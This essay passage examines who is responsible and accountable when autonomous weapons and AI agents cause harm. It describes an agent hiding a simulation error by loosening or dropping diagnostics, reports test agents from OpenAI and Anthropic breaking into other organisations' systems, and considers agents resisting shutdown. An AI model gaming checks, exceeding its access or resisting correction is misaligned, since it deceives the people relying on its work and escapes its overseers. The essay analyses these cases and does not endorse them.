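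His argument is stronger when the kind of error is new. He imagines a toy robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Even if nobody at the factory had thought of galloping, anyone who sells a robot that invents new ways of moving, and that will be used near small children, should have considered what it might do. This case therefore looks a lot like that of the driver who never checked the mirror.

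As far as anyone has reported, neither drone strike depended on learning during use. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained it before the flight, so investigators could read the kinds of target from its code. The launch crew at Bakhmut apparently had no doubt about the result, though many artillery officers could not predict theirs with such confidence. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said.

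### Sparrow's case

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the argument as it applies to weapons. He imagines that an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It has identified them correctly. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that killing them would frighten the soldiers looking on. This would be a war crime if a human had done it, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial.

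The reasoning runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices that the machine made for itself.
3. Neither is the commander who sent it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So it is wrong to fight with such a weapon.

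Sparrow's argument concerns a demanding kind of autonomy, in which a machine acts on reasons that depend on its own "desires", "beliefs" and "values", and can revise its beliefs from experience. He accepts that the weapons of his own day were more like artillery, which sometimes lands in the wrong place, and that whoever orders their use remains responsible for them. A drone that recognises propane tanks has nothing resembling values. Anyone who uses his argument against the Bakhmut or Zaporizhzhia drones therefore has to explain why they should be treated differently from artillery.

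### The programmer

Sparrow gives two reasons for not holding the programmers responsible. They may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the buyer has accepted the risk. And if the machine really is autonomous, it can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

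The warning is a good defence if it is honest and specific. The comparison with parents is much less convincing, because programmers, unlike parents, design what they make to a specification and sell it to an army. Releasing a weapon whose values they can't predict is their own act, and it sounds reckless. They escape blame only if they had good grounds for thinking that the machine would behave acceptably.

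The question is easier at Zaporizhzhia. Engineers trained the drone to find propane tanks, and it was easy to foresee what would happen when a warhead went off beside one. Whether those engineers deserve blame depends on what they thought the weapon was for and what they knew about its use, not on the machine's autonomy.

### The commander

Sparrow takes seriously the obvious suggestion that the commander is to blame, but the more autonomous the machine, the more likely the commander is to be blamed unfairly for decisions he or she did not control. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will go astray and answers for them. When a machine chooses its own targets, however, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it.

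Sparrow compares this with the use of child soldiers. Children have enough autonomy that the adults who command them don't fully control them, but not enough to be responsible for what they do. He thinks robots are likely to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, turn the comparison against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, an armed group in central Africa, abducted children and made them kill. Simpson and Müller hold that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for those killings. Kony's purpose was murder, which makes the example a little too easy, but their point also holds when the purpose is innocent. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and lets him drive off alone is negligent, even though the learner is nearly competent.

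This reply settles the cases in which somebody was careless. But unlike a learner who passes the driving test, a machine that passes every test still cannot be held responsible for what it does. If the commander sent a well-tested machine on a suitable mission and it did something terrible that testing gave no reason to expect, the commander was not negligent, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

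The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to the idea of control behind Sparrow's premise. Commanders don't determine what human subordinates do either, yet we think they control much of it. On Himmelreich's view, a commander can control an outcome by giving or withholding an order on which it reliably depends. This fits Bakhmut, where those soldiers would not have died that way without the launch, and death in the area was close to certain with it. No order reliably led to the bombing of the surrendering soldiers, however, so the objection succeeds for the ordinary results of using a weapon but not for a freak result like that one.

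Simpson and Müller accept that a "blameworthiness" gap remains, and they illustrate it with a bridge. The engineer must build the bridge to a required standard, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge with a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. But if the bridge collapses after rain so heavy that it should be expected only once in 300 years, nobody is at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

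Sometimes a single failure cannot show whether a product meets its standard. Simpson and Müller suppose that no more than 1 in 1,000 people who take a certain malaria drug should hallucinate. One hallucinating patient is consistent with that limit, so judging the drug requires figures for the whole population. Simpson and Müller hold that the company is responsible for the harm even when it is not to blame, because it knowingly sells a drug that can cause it. The same reasoning applies to the air base. One destroyed medical flight doesn't show that the commander chose badly, but the system's record over many nights might.

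Simpson and Müller judge a weapon morally by whether it redistributes risk fairly, and they think some killer robots will do so. There is a good case that the air-defence system does, because it makes fewer mistakes than human crews and so exposes passing aircraft to less danger. The case is much weaker for an attack drone that spares its own side's soldiers by putting farmers in more danger. Their argument is the most successful reply to Sparrow, because it admits that some deaths will be nobody's fault and explains why that need not make the weapon wrong.

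### The machine

Sparrow thinks that holding someone responsible requires being able to punish them, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could lock up or destroy a robot, but a grieving relative would not accept mechanical wear or damage as justice. The robot's suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. If a machine could suffer like that, sending it to war in place of a human soldier would spare nobody, because the machine would itself be a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls Sparrow's argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

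Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, partly because holding someone responsible includes demanding an explanation and correcting behaviour as well as punishing. People can direct some of these responses at a machine as well as at those behind it. This is true, and it gives society something useful to do after a robot kills, but it does not mean that anybody is to blame. DeBardeleben's remark about retraining applies here, because engineers who correct a system repair it without giving the relatives what they were asking for.

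### Does somebody have to be to blame?

The argument's moral force comes mostly from its premise about just war, which Sparrow defends by appeal to respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". He holds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He also argues on practical grounds that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people who committed them.

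Sparrow objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to find anyone responsible for the deaths they cause, and he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason. He does not require a culprit for every death, and he regards accidents in war as regrettable failures. A critic can therefore accept the premise but deny that autonomous weapons typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible, which is roughly what Himmelreich's point about control suggests.

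Peter Königs questions the premise that a responsibility gap is bad. If everyone involved took proper care, it may be correct that nobody is to blame. A society that still insisted on finding a culprit would have to punish an innocent person. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* combines both criticisms, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem.

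Königs's challenge is hard to answer on the question of who deserves blame, but it doesn't defeat the practical defence. If an army can arrange its weapons so that nobody is ever at fault, its officers have less reason to be careful, and more people may die. That is a reason to assign duties clearly before a machine flies. The people below face much the same danger whether the responsibility gap was there all along or officials created it by writing vague job descriptions.

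John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. Suppose an air-defence crew has one missile left and two drones are approaching, one heading for a clinic and the other for a school. Whatever the crew decides, they will have let people die, and they may feel guilty about it for life. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) describes choices like this, in which every option leads to harms that leave "moral residue". If a machine made the choice, perhaps nobody would have to live with that guilt.

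There is something humane in this relief, but it applies in fewer cases than it seems to. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether and how the machine should rank clinics and schools, and that person still faces a version of the choice. The relief is also available to people who shouldn't have it, and would probably comfort an officer who sends drones over a village.

### Taking responsibility

People sometimes accept responsibility for things that were not their fault. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, even an attentive parent will apologise and pay. Maximilian Kiener argues that people can likewise voluntarily take on the duty to answer for harm that AI causes.

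Suppose the commander of the air base goes to the families after the medical flight and says, "I gave the order, and I will answer for what happened." The families then have someone who owes them an explanation and whatever repair is possible. This is valuable even if questions about control remain unresolved. But volunteering to answer for an act doesn't make someone guilty of it, so a court should not convict the commander on the basis of the offer. The commander could also have chosen not to make it, so an institution that wanted to rely on such promises would have to make them a condition of the job.

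Kiener's idea is a problem for the institutional argument because it suggests that people can take on the duty to answer for a mission without having had authority over it. A defender of the argument can still reply that a volunteer with no power over the system cannot prevent another disaster, even after apologising for the first.

### Tracking and tracing

Much of the policy debate asks for "meaningful human control" and avoids the word "blame". The phrase comes from Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who wanted such control over each individual attack, but for years it had no detailed definition. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition that sets two conditions.

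Wood (2026) quotes both conditions in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. Tracking requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Tracing requires the system's actions to lead back to at least one person who properly grasps their moral significance. The air-defence system tracks the commander's reasons if it would hold fire on recognising a medical flight, since sparing such flights is one of those reasons. Its actions trace back to the commander if the commander understands what the system can and can't do and what is morally at stake in using it.

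A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. The soldier who lays a landmine may understand what it does, but the mine responds only to weight. A drone might be excellent at sparing civilians while nobody in the unit that launches it understands how it does this or when it would fail to. Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, and an operator who approves targets without understanding them would not satisfy tracing.

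If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the Bakhmut drones met the tracing condition, because the people who launched them understood very well what would happen. The drones failed the tracking condition, because a weapon that kills everything it sees would also have killed a medic or a soldier with his hands up. The Zaporizhzhia drone may have closely tracked its operators' reasons until it hit a building. But the definition requires tracking the relevant *moral* reasons, which include protecting the people at a petrol station, whether or not the operators cared about that.

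*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* warns against confusing the ability to trace a decision to someone with accountability, and more generally against treating compliance with rules as if it were judgment. For example, a complete record of who signed what could identify a captain who had no time to read what they were signing.

### A weapon beyond recall

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield. Wood replies that this asks too much, because international law requires the people who use weapons, not the weapons themselves, to respond to reasons.

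Wood's main example is an office thermostat. If you set it to 72°F and forget that a colleague is coming whose medical condition will make the room too cold for them, the failure is yours. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but it is still under your control. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle and is using it criminally, even though he can't predict where the bullets will land.

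Wood argues that people can control a weapon they cannot recall by limiting it beforehand. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible user would keep it away from farmland, or launch it only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out. The user can also restrict its range, its running time, its explosive charge and the sensor readings that count as a target. Each restriction removes some of the things that could go wrong. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them, and holds that control over the policy is what matters.

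Wood distinguishes "will-extending" systems like these, which carry out what their user has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which decide in the user's place. The argument assumes that users act in good faith, and it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, which are the machines that worried Matthias.

The natural reply is that circumstances may change after launch. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that once jamming cuts off contact with a drone, nobody can verify what it detected or attacked, even afterwards, and human control becomes an illusion. Discussing Zaporizhzhia, Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks, "Who intended those deaths?", and answers that the operators had selected a category of target rather than a victim.

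Zaporizhzhia is a poor example of the problem, though, because the operators had picked out a particular petrol station, and anyone who does that in an inhabited city can foresee that people may die there. Perhaps nobody intended that student's death, but somebody intended an explosion where she, or someone like her, was likely to be. On Wood's account, the drone extended its operators' will, and the crash into the building was like a shell falling short.

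The farmer on the tractor is a better example. The commander had done what Wood recommends, choosing a quiet area in the middle of the night, and the farmer was out anyway. A soldier on the spot might have noticed the plough, but the drone could not, and nobody could call it back. Wood has shown that the commander controlled the *risk* of such a death and is answerable for whether that risk was reasonable, but not that the commander controlled the death itself. We accept the same limit for artillery, so this is a good argument that such weapons can be permissible, but a weaker one that nothing is lost when people can no longer intervene.

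A gap of this sort shouldn't last long. Once a drone has destroyed a tractor at 2 a.m., commanders who hear about it know that some farmers work at night, and they have no excuse if it happens again. But they may not hear about it. As Small Wars Journal observes, weapons that operate without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so an army that never inspects the sites of its strikes can stay ignorant for years. At Bakhmut, someone did inspect the site. A duty to inspect the results of unobserved strikes would do more to close the gap than a lot of philosophical argument.

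### Command responsibility

Criminal law can blame commanders for acts that others chose. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This applies even to commanders who ordered nothing, and "should have known" covers those who were negligent in not finding out.

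The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines poorly because it needs a subordinate who has committed a crime. Most serious crimes require intent or knowledge. If a drone has neither, it has committed no such crime, and the commander has not failed to prevent one. The duty to punish makes no sense either. The commander may also have no warning. One who hears that a platoon has been beating prisoners has reason to expect more abuse, but the evidence that a drone confuses tractors with tanks may be in a test report that the manufacturer never shares. *If Robots Kill, Who is to Blame?* notes that it is hard to hold commanders responsible for an atrocity that they did not order and could not feasibly have foreseen or prevented.

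A more natural view would treat the drone as a weapon and the commander as its user. Some lawyers think existing law already does this, since whoever deploys a system must take precautions and is responsible for the results. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that international criminal law requires human intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose system kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution. Both views can be right, because a commander can have a legal duty to take care, and the state can owe compensation for a breach, without any individual being guilty of a war crime, as is often the case with ordinary negligence in the use of artillery.

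At Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station and launched the drone, so a prosecutor would not need to attribute intent to the machine. If the attack was a crime, their superiors could be liable under command responsibility in the usual way, because the subordinates were human. It would be harder to prove who those people were, what they knew about the site and whether it was a lawful target. At Bakhmut, the reported dead were enemy soldiers, whom the law of war generally allows an army to attack. If one of them had been wounded or surrendering, a crew who knew that the drones would kill everything they detected could hardly have claimed that the death was unforeseen.

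### Schwarz on answering to persons

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks this way of discussing the subject leaves out too much. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she wrote that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" from a military world built around AI. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she argues that, despite a vast literature, nobody has resolved the responsibility gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Attention has gone instead to "responsible AI", responsibility by design, and compliance with the law of war. She thinks these projects are important, but that what is lawful is not always ethical.

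Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin roots meaning to pledge again, and so to answer when someone addresses you. On this view, responsibility is a relation between people in which those affected by a use of force count as humans, not data points. She wants us to ask less about how to make a weapon comply with the law and more about whether present conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future.

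The history of a word can't settle what we owe one another, and the relation Schwarz describes was already weak before AI. A gunner who shells a map reference never knows whom he has hit. If responsibility needs a real encounter between people, much of human warfare has lacked it for a century, and autonomous weapons are only the latest step. Schwarz could accept this and say it is a reason to stop.

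Her account does explain why relatives want an answer even when nobody was at fault, which the argument about blame does not. The families in Zaporizhzhia could learn from a record of the drone's sensor readings how it came to hit the building, but they would still want to hear from whoever chose the petrol station.

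## Accountability: who must answer, and to whom

Whoever picked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is responsible for that choice even if nobody ever learns their name. Accountability also requires a body that can summon that person, question them and act on the answers. In the middle of a war, the families may have no such body to turn to.

### Actor and forum

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional tribunal. It runs in a sequence:

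1. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement.
3. The actor may face consequences.

The consequences can be formal or informal. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, but Bovens also counts the damage the publicity did to her career as a consequence. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no power to punish and leaves that to parliament. But consequences have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

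This definition deliberately separates accountability from transparency and control. Publishing a machine's logs makes its operation transparent, but nobody in particular has to read them. People can also control an actor through orders or incentives without asking it to justify anything. The political scientist Arthur Lupia disagrees about control. His definition, which Bovens quotes, makes an actor accountable to anyone who can control it.

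If Lupia is right, a program that its owner can rewrite at will is more accountable than any employee, and the premise that machines cannot answer is false. The best reason to prefer the narrow definition is that people often owe an account to somebody who does not control them, as a surgeon does to a court. Likewise, an army's power to rewrite its drone's software does not help the family of a farmer the drone has killed.

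### Responsibility, liability and alignment

A scientist who fakes a result is responsible for it. If nobody ever checks the work, the scientist is never accountable for it.

In government, people are often accountable for mistakes they are not personally to blame for. Suppose a clerk in a benefits office loses a file and a family goes without money for two months. In countries such as the UK and the Netherlands, the minister has to answer to parliament for this, and may have to resign, even without ever having heard of the clerk. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people can answer only for what they decided themselves. Questioning the minister is still worthwhile, but only because the minister can demand an explanation from the office, change its procedures and discipline its staff.

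Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty. Under strict liability, which applies in parts of the food industry, a company must compensate a customer it has made ill even if everyone there was careful, but it doesn't have to explain anything.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. According to DeBardeleben, alignment concerns whether the model will behave well, while accountability concerns what happens when it does not. A laboratory could run a very well-behaved agent while answering to nobody, or a badly behaved one under strict outside review.

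### The accountability asymmetry

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, builds his argument on the agent sent to rescue a failed simulation. If the simulation models a closed system, its total energy should stay constant, so a diagnostic that shows the total slowly drifting suggests that something is wrong with the physics. The agent could loosen the tolerance, drop the diagnostic, or add artificial damping, which smooths the instability away. Any of these might complete the job while hiding the evidence that the scientists most need. The agent might also reach the same result through a series of small changes, each of which looks reasonable.

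A human scientist could do all the same things. The difference, according to DeBardeleben, lies in what bears on the decision:

1. A laboratory can investigate a scientist who hides an error, and can restrict what that scientist may do in future.
2. The scientist knows this when deciding whether to loosen the check.
3. So the possible consequences influence the decision before the scientist makes it.
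4. An AI agent has no career or professional standing to lose.
5. If the agent loosens the check, people investigate, change the agent or its permissions, and bear the costs themselves.
6. So the consequences fall on the people and organisations around the agent, and not on the agent that chose the action.

He calls this mismatch the accountability asymmetry. He argues that laboratories should build restraints into the system before it acts, rather than avoid such agents. The restraints should be in proportion to what the agent can change and how hard the change would be to undo, so an agent that only summarises logs needs very few.

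An agent has to predict what its changes will do to a simulation in order to plan, but however intelligent it is, predicting a consequence is different from bearing it. The agent may correctly predict that a looser tolerance will conceal a modelling error, and loosen it anyway because it is rewarded for finishing the task. DeBardeleben accepts that better prediction will often make agents safer. If the objective is wrong, though, better prediction also helps the agent find shortcuts that cause harm later.

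The argument's claim about deterrence is weaker than it looks, because training can also shape an agent's behaviour before it acts. If engineers have penalised a model thousands of times for hiding errors, it may be less likely to hide one than a scientist who vaguely fears a disciplinary committee. DeBardeleben admits that the pressure on humans is often weak, but replies that the goals a model learns can differ from those its trainers intended. They can, but this is a claim about how well training works, so it belongs with the performance argument and will weaken if training improves.

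The institutional argument depends on the part of the asymmetry that holds however the agent is trained. Even if the agent rarely hides an error, when it does, a forum cannot hold to account whatever chose to hide it.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

When an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, many people said it "went rogue". DeBardeleben thinks this puts accountability in the wrong place. On the available evidence, the agent kept pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it after the barriers around it had failed. If it had gone rogue, the obvious remedy would be a better-behaved model, but he thinks the more important question is how an agent trying to do well on a test came to have power over another company's computers.

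In its statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. These measures are sensible precautions, and about as close as anyone can come to imprisoning a model. But they control the prototype without holding it accountable, because it did not have to justify itself to anyone.

OpenAI's case shows the difference between volunteering information and having to give it. The company first published its own account and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. In October the European Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had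 found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

It is uncertain whether the companies will face consequences. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. However, the EU's AI Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. If they are right, the Commission can ask about the break-ins but cannot punish anyone for them under the Act, so it would not be holding the companies to account on Bovens's definition.

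OpenAI also has to answer in California's courts. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued the company in September. The group's founder wants legal mechanisms "that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit". In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued, asking a judge to order changes in the company's practices and impose financial penalties. OpenAI responded that Bonta had singled it out when other major AI firms faced similar challenges (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*).

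Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that, under a Californian law in effect since January 2026, a defendant that developed or used an AI can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In the nonprofit's case, OpenAI therefore has to defend its own conduct rather than simply blame the agent, though the law does not prove that OpenAI did anything unlawful.

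### Is it enough to make the company pay?

Nobody holds an autopilot accountable for a crash. If it flies a plane into a hillside, investigators question the airline and the manufacturer, and courts can make them pay. Perhaps we should treat AI agents the same way and hold the organizations that build and operate them accountable, rather than the agents themselves.

DeBardeleben thinks this objection is partly right. He does not want to turn a model into a legal person or move blame away from the company that uses it. But he replies that liability only determines who pays after a failure, and something also has to stop the agent from switching off the diagnostic.

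I think this reply would persuade few defenders of liability.

The threat of having to pay, like the threat of dismissal, works in advance, because a manufacturer that expects to pay for crashes will test its autopilot before selling it. DeBardeleben himself wants companies to turn their liability into preventive controls. His point shows that somebody has to build those controls, which the objector can accept.

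There are better reasons to think that liability is not enough. A plane crash is obvious, but if the agent hides the simulation's error well, the laboratory publishes a false result and nobody knows there is anything to sue over. Even when victims know they were harmed, they may receive money instead of an explanation. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* proposes no-fault insurance for medical AI, partly because strict liability can put heavy burdens on people who did nothing wrong. Under such a scheme, a patient misdiagnosed by a machine would receive compensation, and no one would be liable. That may well be a good way to pay for injuries, but unless something else required it, nobody would have to tell the patient what went wrong.

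The objection is much stronger if the company has to be accountable as well as liable. A company can explain itself, answer questions and suffer consequences, so it meets every part of Bovens's definition. He notes that courts often prefer to deal directly with an organisation, which saves them from working out which official did what. If a company can answer for an autopilot, it can also answer for an AI agent. The institutional argument is then incomplete without a further reason why an individual person must hold authority over the mission.

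### Could a machine face sanctions?

A company has no body to imprison, yet courts punish companies. Perhaps they could punish machines as well.

The philosopher Christian List develops this comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). One of his examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures. Even so, the legal system never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate, because it focused on individual guilt and did not treat the company as an agent in its own right. List thinks it should have, and that sanctions could then have targeted the company's assets or its permission to operate.

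On List's account, an entity is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it chooses. Many companies meet these conditions with the help of ethics committees and compliance departments. List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet them, though he accepts that early AI systems did not come close. He suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) quotes Gabriel Hallevy, who argues that since criminal law applies to corporations, exempting AI systems, which resemble humans more closely, would be unreasonable.

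The comparison leaves out how punishing a company works. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that when a court holds an organisation responsible, its individual members suffer the consequences and individual officials have to respond. The managers of a fined company may lose their bonuses or their jobs, and they decide what the company does next. An AI agent has no managers inside it. Its owner could give it a bank account and a court could empty the account, but this would not affect the agent's behaviour unless it cared about the money.

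Engineers might one day build an agent that cares about money, reputation or its own survival. Such an agent might resist shutdown or hide its defects, so DeBardeleben thinks sanctions would help only if people could impose them reliably and without giving the agent new reasons to escape control.

Humans who are held accountable also hide mistakes to protect their careers, and the scientist in the example might conceal the drift for that reason. With machines, however, people can choose whether to create this motive. They can already shut the agent down, so it would be odd to make it fear shutdown just so they could threaten it.

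List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives are, with insurance or other assets behind them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that insisting on a moral machine could keep useful medical systems away from patients, even though regulators can already check how well these systems perform and withdraw the dangerous ones. It also argues that if a company holds the money and the responsibility, this is just ordinary corporate responsibility. That seems right for now, because until somebody builds a machine that meets List's conditions, his proposal leaves responsibility with people and companies.

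### Many hands

Critics can also attack the human side of the comparison. The scientist who loosens a check is an unusually easy case, because one person did one thing. In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to say who is responsible. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Bovens describes how people join a committee, add some rules, and leave before anyone discovers that the rules don't work. The organisation's conduct then results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

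Even a powerful forum may decide not to name those responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people, read top-secret documents and published a 567-page report, but it deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Thompson recounts that one of its co-chairs later said a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. If this is how humans answer for grave failures, a critic may fairly ask what we would lose by handing the decisions to machines.

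Software can make the problem worse. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine an employee who uses a program to rank job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every post, give her little time and have not trained her properly, so she does not know that it is unsuitable for some posts. If she works for a public body and an unsuccessful applicant asks her to explain the decision, she can truthfully reply that the ranking seemed the fairest method available. The applicant still doesn't learn what went wrong. The managers could say more, but neither they nor the company that wrote the program owes the applicant an explanation.

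Loi and Spielkamp call this imperfect delegation. It can arise because responsibility is spread among several people, because someone else pushes the user to accept the software, or because the user doesn't understand it. They acknowledge that none of these causes is unique to AI. In their view, auditors can have a right to ask specific questions and get truthful answers, while a court or another body has the power to punish, so the public does not have to question every official directly.

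Thompson goes further and proposes deciding in advance who must answer. Organisations would appoint particular people to look for dangerous flaws in how the organisation works, and to correct or report them. If these overseers fail and a disaster follows, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many others contributed to it. Thompson admits that the overseers' need for independence conflicts with their need for inside knowledge, which often comes from friendships with the people they oversee.

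He also rejects a common excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If one person can use this excuse, so can everyone else who might have done the job, and then nobody is responsible. An engineer who switches off a safeguard because a colleague would have done it anyway is still answerable for doing so.

The problem of many hands shows that putting a human in charge may achieve very little, though it does not show that machines can answer for failures. A company could appoint someone to confirm, before each test, that an agent cannot escape. That person could properly answer for a failure if they had the time and knowledge to check and the power to stop the test. Otherwise, they would be in much the same position as the employee with the ranking program.

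### What remains of the premise

A machine can do part of what a forum asks of an actor. It can keep a complete record, and a language model can also explain its action and answer further questions, although its explanation may not describe what produced the action. Present systems fail mainly at the last stage, when the actor faces consequences, because there is little that a forum could threaten to take away from them. DeBardeleben observes that most of these systems have no lasting preferences about their own future, and that a language model often carries nothing over from one request to the next unless developers arrange for it.

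The premise that machines cannot answer is true of today's machines because of how people build them. Engin and colleagues hold the stronger view that authorisation is by nature a relationship between humans. Companies count somewhat against this view, since a company is not a human being and can still answer to a court. But it answers through human beings, so the example doesn't refute the view.

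The premise also supports a weaker conclusion than the institutional argument's. Ministers answer for their clerks and companies for their autopilots, so a person can answer for a decision without having made it. But that person must have had enough power over the system to make a difference, and a forum must be able to call them to account. The commander of the air base could meet both conditions. An inquiry could ask why the commander trusted the air-defence system, what limits the order set and who was watching that night. If it asked why the system mistook a medical flight for a drone, the commander could only pass on what the engineers had found.

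## Legitimacy: why a correct decision may still lack standing

A retired judge watches a burglary trial from the public gallery. While the jury is out, she writes her own judgment, finding the man guilty and sentencing him to two years in prison. She makes no mistake of fact or law, and a day later the court reaches the same verdict and sentence. But her judgment gives no one the authority to detain him, so her friends would be committing kidnapping if they locked him in a cellar overnight because of it.

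The retired judge is responsible for her verdict, because she reached it herself and understood what it meant. A court could also make her account for it. But the verdict lacks legitimacy, a rightful claim on the man it concerns. An air-defence system that was always right about its targets might also lack legitimacy, and finding somebody to answer for the system would not necessarily make it legitimate.

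### Having the right and seeming to have it

Moral legitimacy is the rightful claim itself, while perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision has one. Either can exist without the other. A conman who poses as a judge and passes sentence has perceived legitimacy until people discover the fraud. A proper court's verdicts still bind people even if a false rumour has destroyed the town's confidence in it.

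People also disagree about where moral legitimacy comes from. On one view it comes from good results, so a body may decide for others if its decisions serve them well. On another it comes from fair procedure: the law gives the body its power, the parties can speak, the body gives reasons, and someone can hear an appeal. (Raz and Estlund disagree about authority along similar lines.) The retired judge's verdict has a perfect result but no such procedure behind it. A defender of the first view can reply that if any competent person could jail burglars, the results would soon be terrible. That's a good reply, but it justifies the procedure only by its results, and a machine might achieve results as good.

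Governments usually claim both kinds of legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient, and ties an agency's legitimacy to legality, reasoned decisions, transparency, participation and review. A program could meet much of that list by applying a lawful rule, printing its reasons and forwarding an appeal. In American law, even the test of fair procedure depends partly on results. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr explain in The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* that courts weigh a method's error rate, the private interests at stake and the demands on government resources, so a cheap and accurate algorithm should do well.

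*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) doubts that the usual standards of legitimacy fit machines. It argues that opacity makes a human government illegitimate only because it leads the government to breach its obligations and violate the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new reason. This would matter a great deal if a machine governed in its own right, but it matters less when a benefits agency buys software, because the agency still owes claimants an explanation.

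### The non-delegable core

One candidate for a new reason comes from Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*. They use the term for governance functions that must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, even if machines could perform them well. Engin and colleagues set out the idea more fully in 2026. A governing decision belongs to the core if it involves any of the following:

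- fundamental rights
- coercive power
- irreversible consequences
- moral judgment that depends on context and that nobody can fully specify in advance

A decision to take a child away from its parents probably involves all four. For such a decision to be legitimate, a person with authority must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding", meaning that they take part in making it. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

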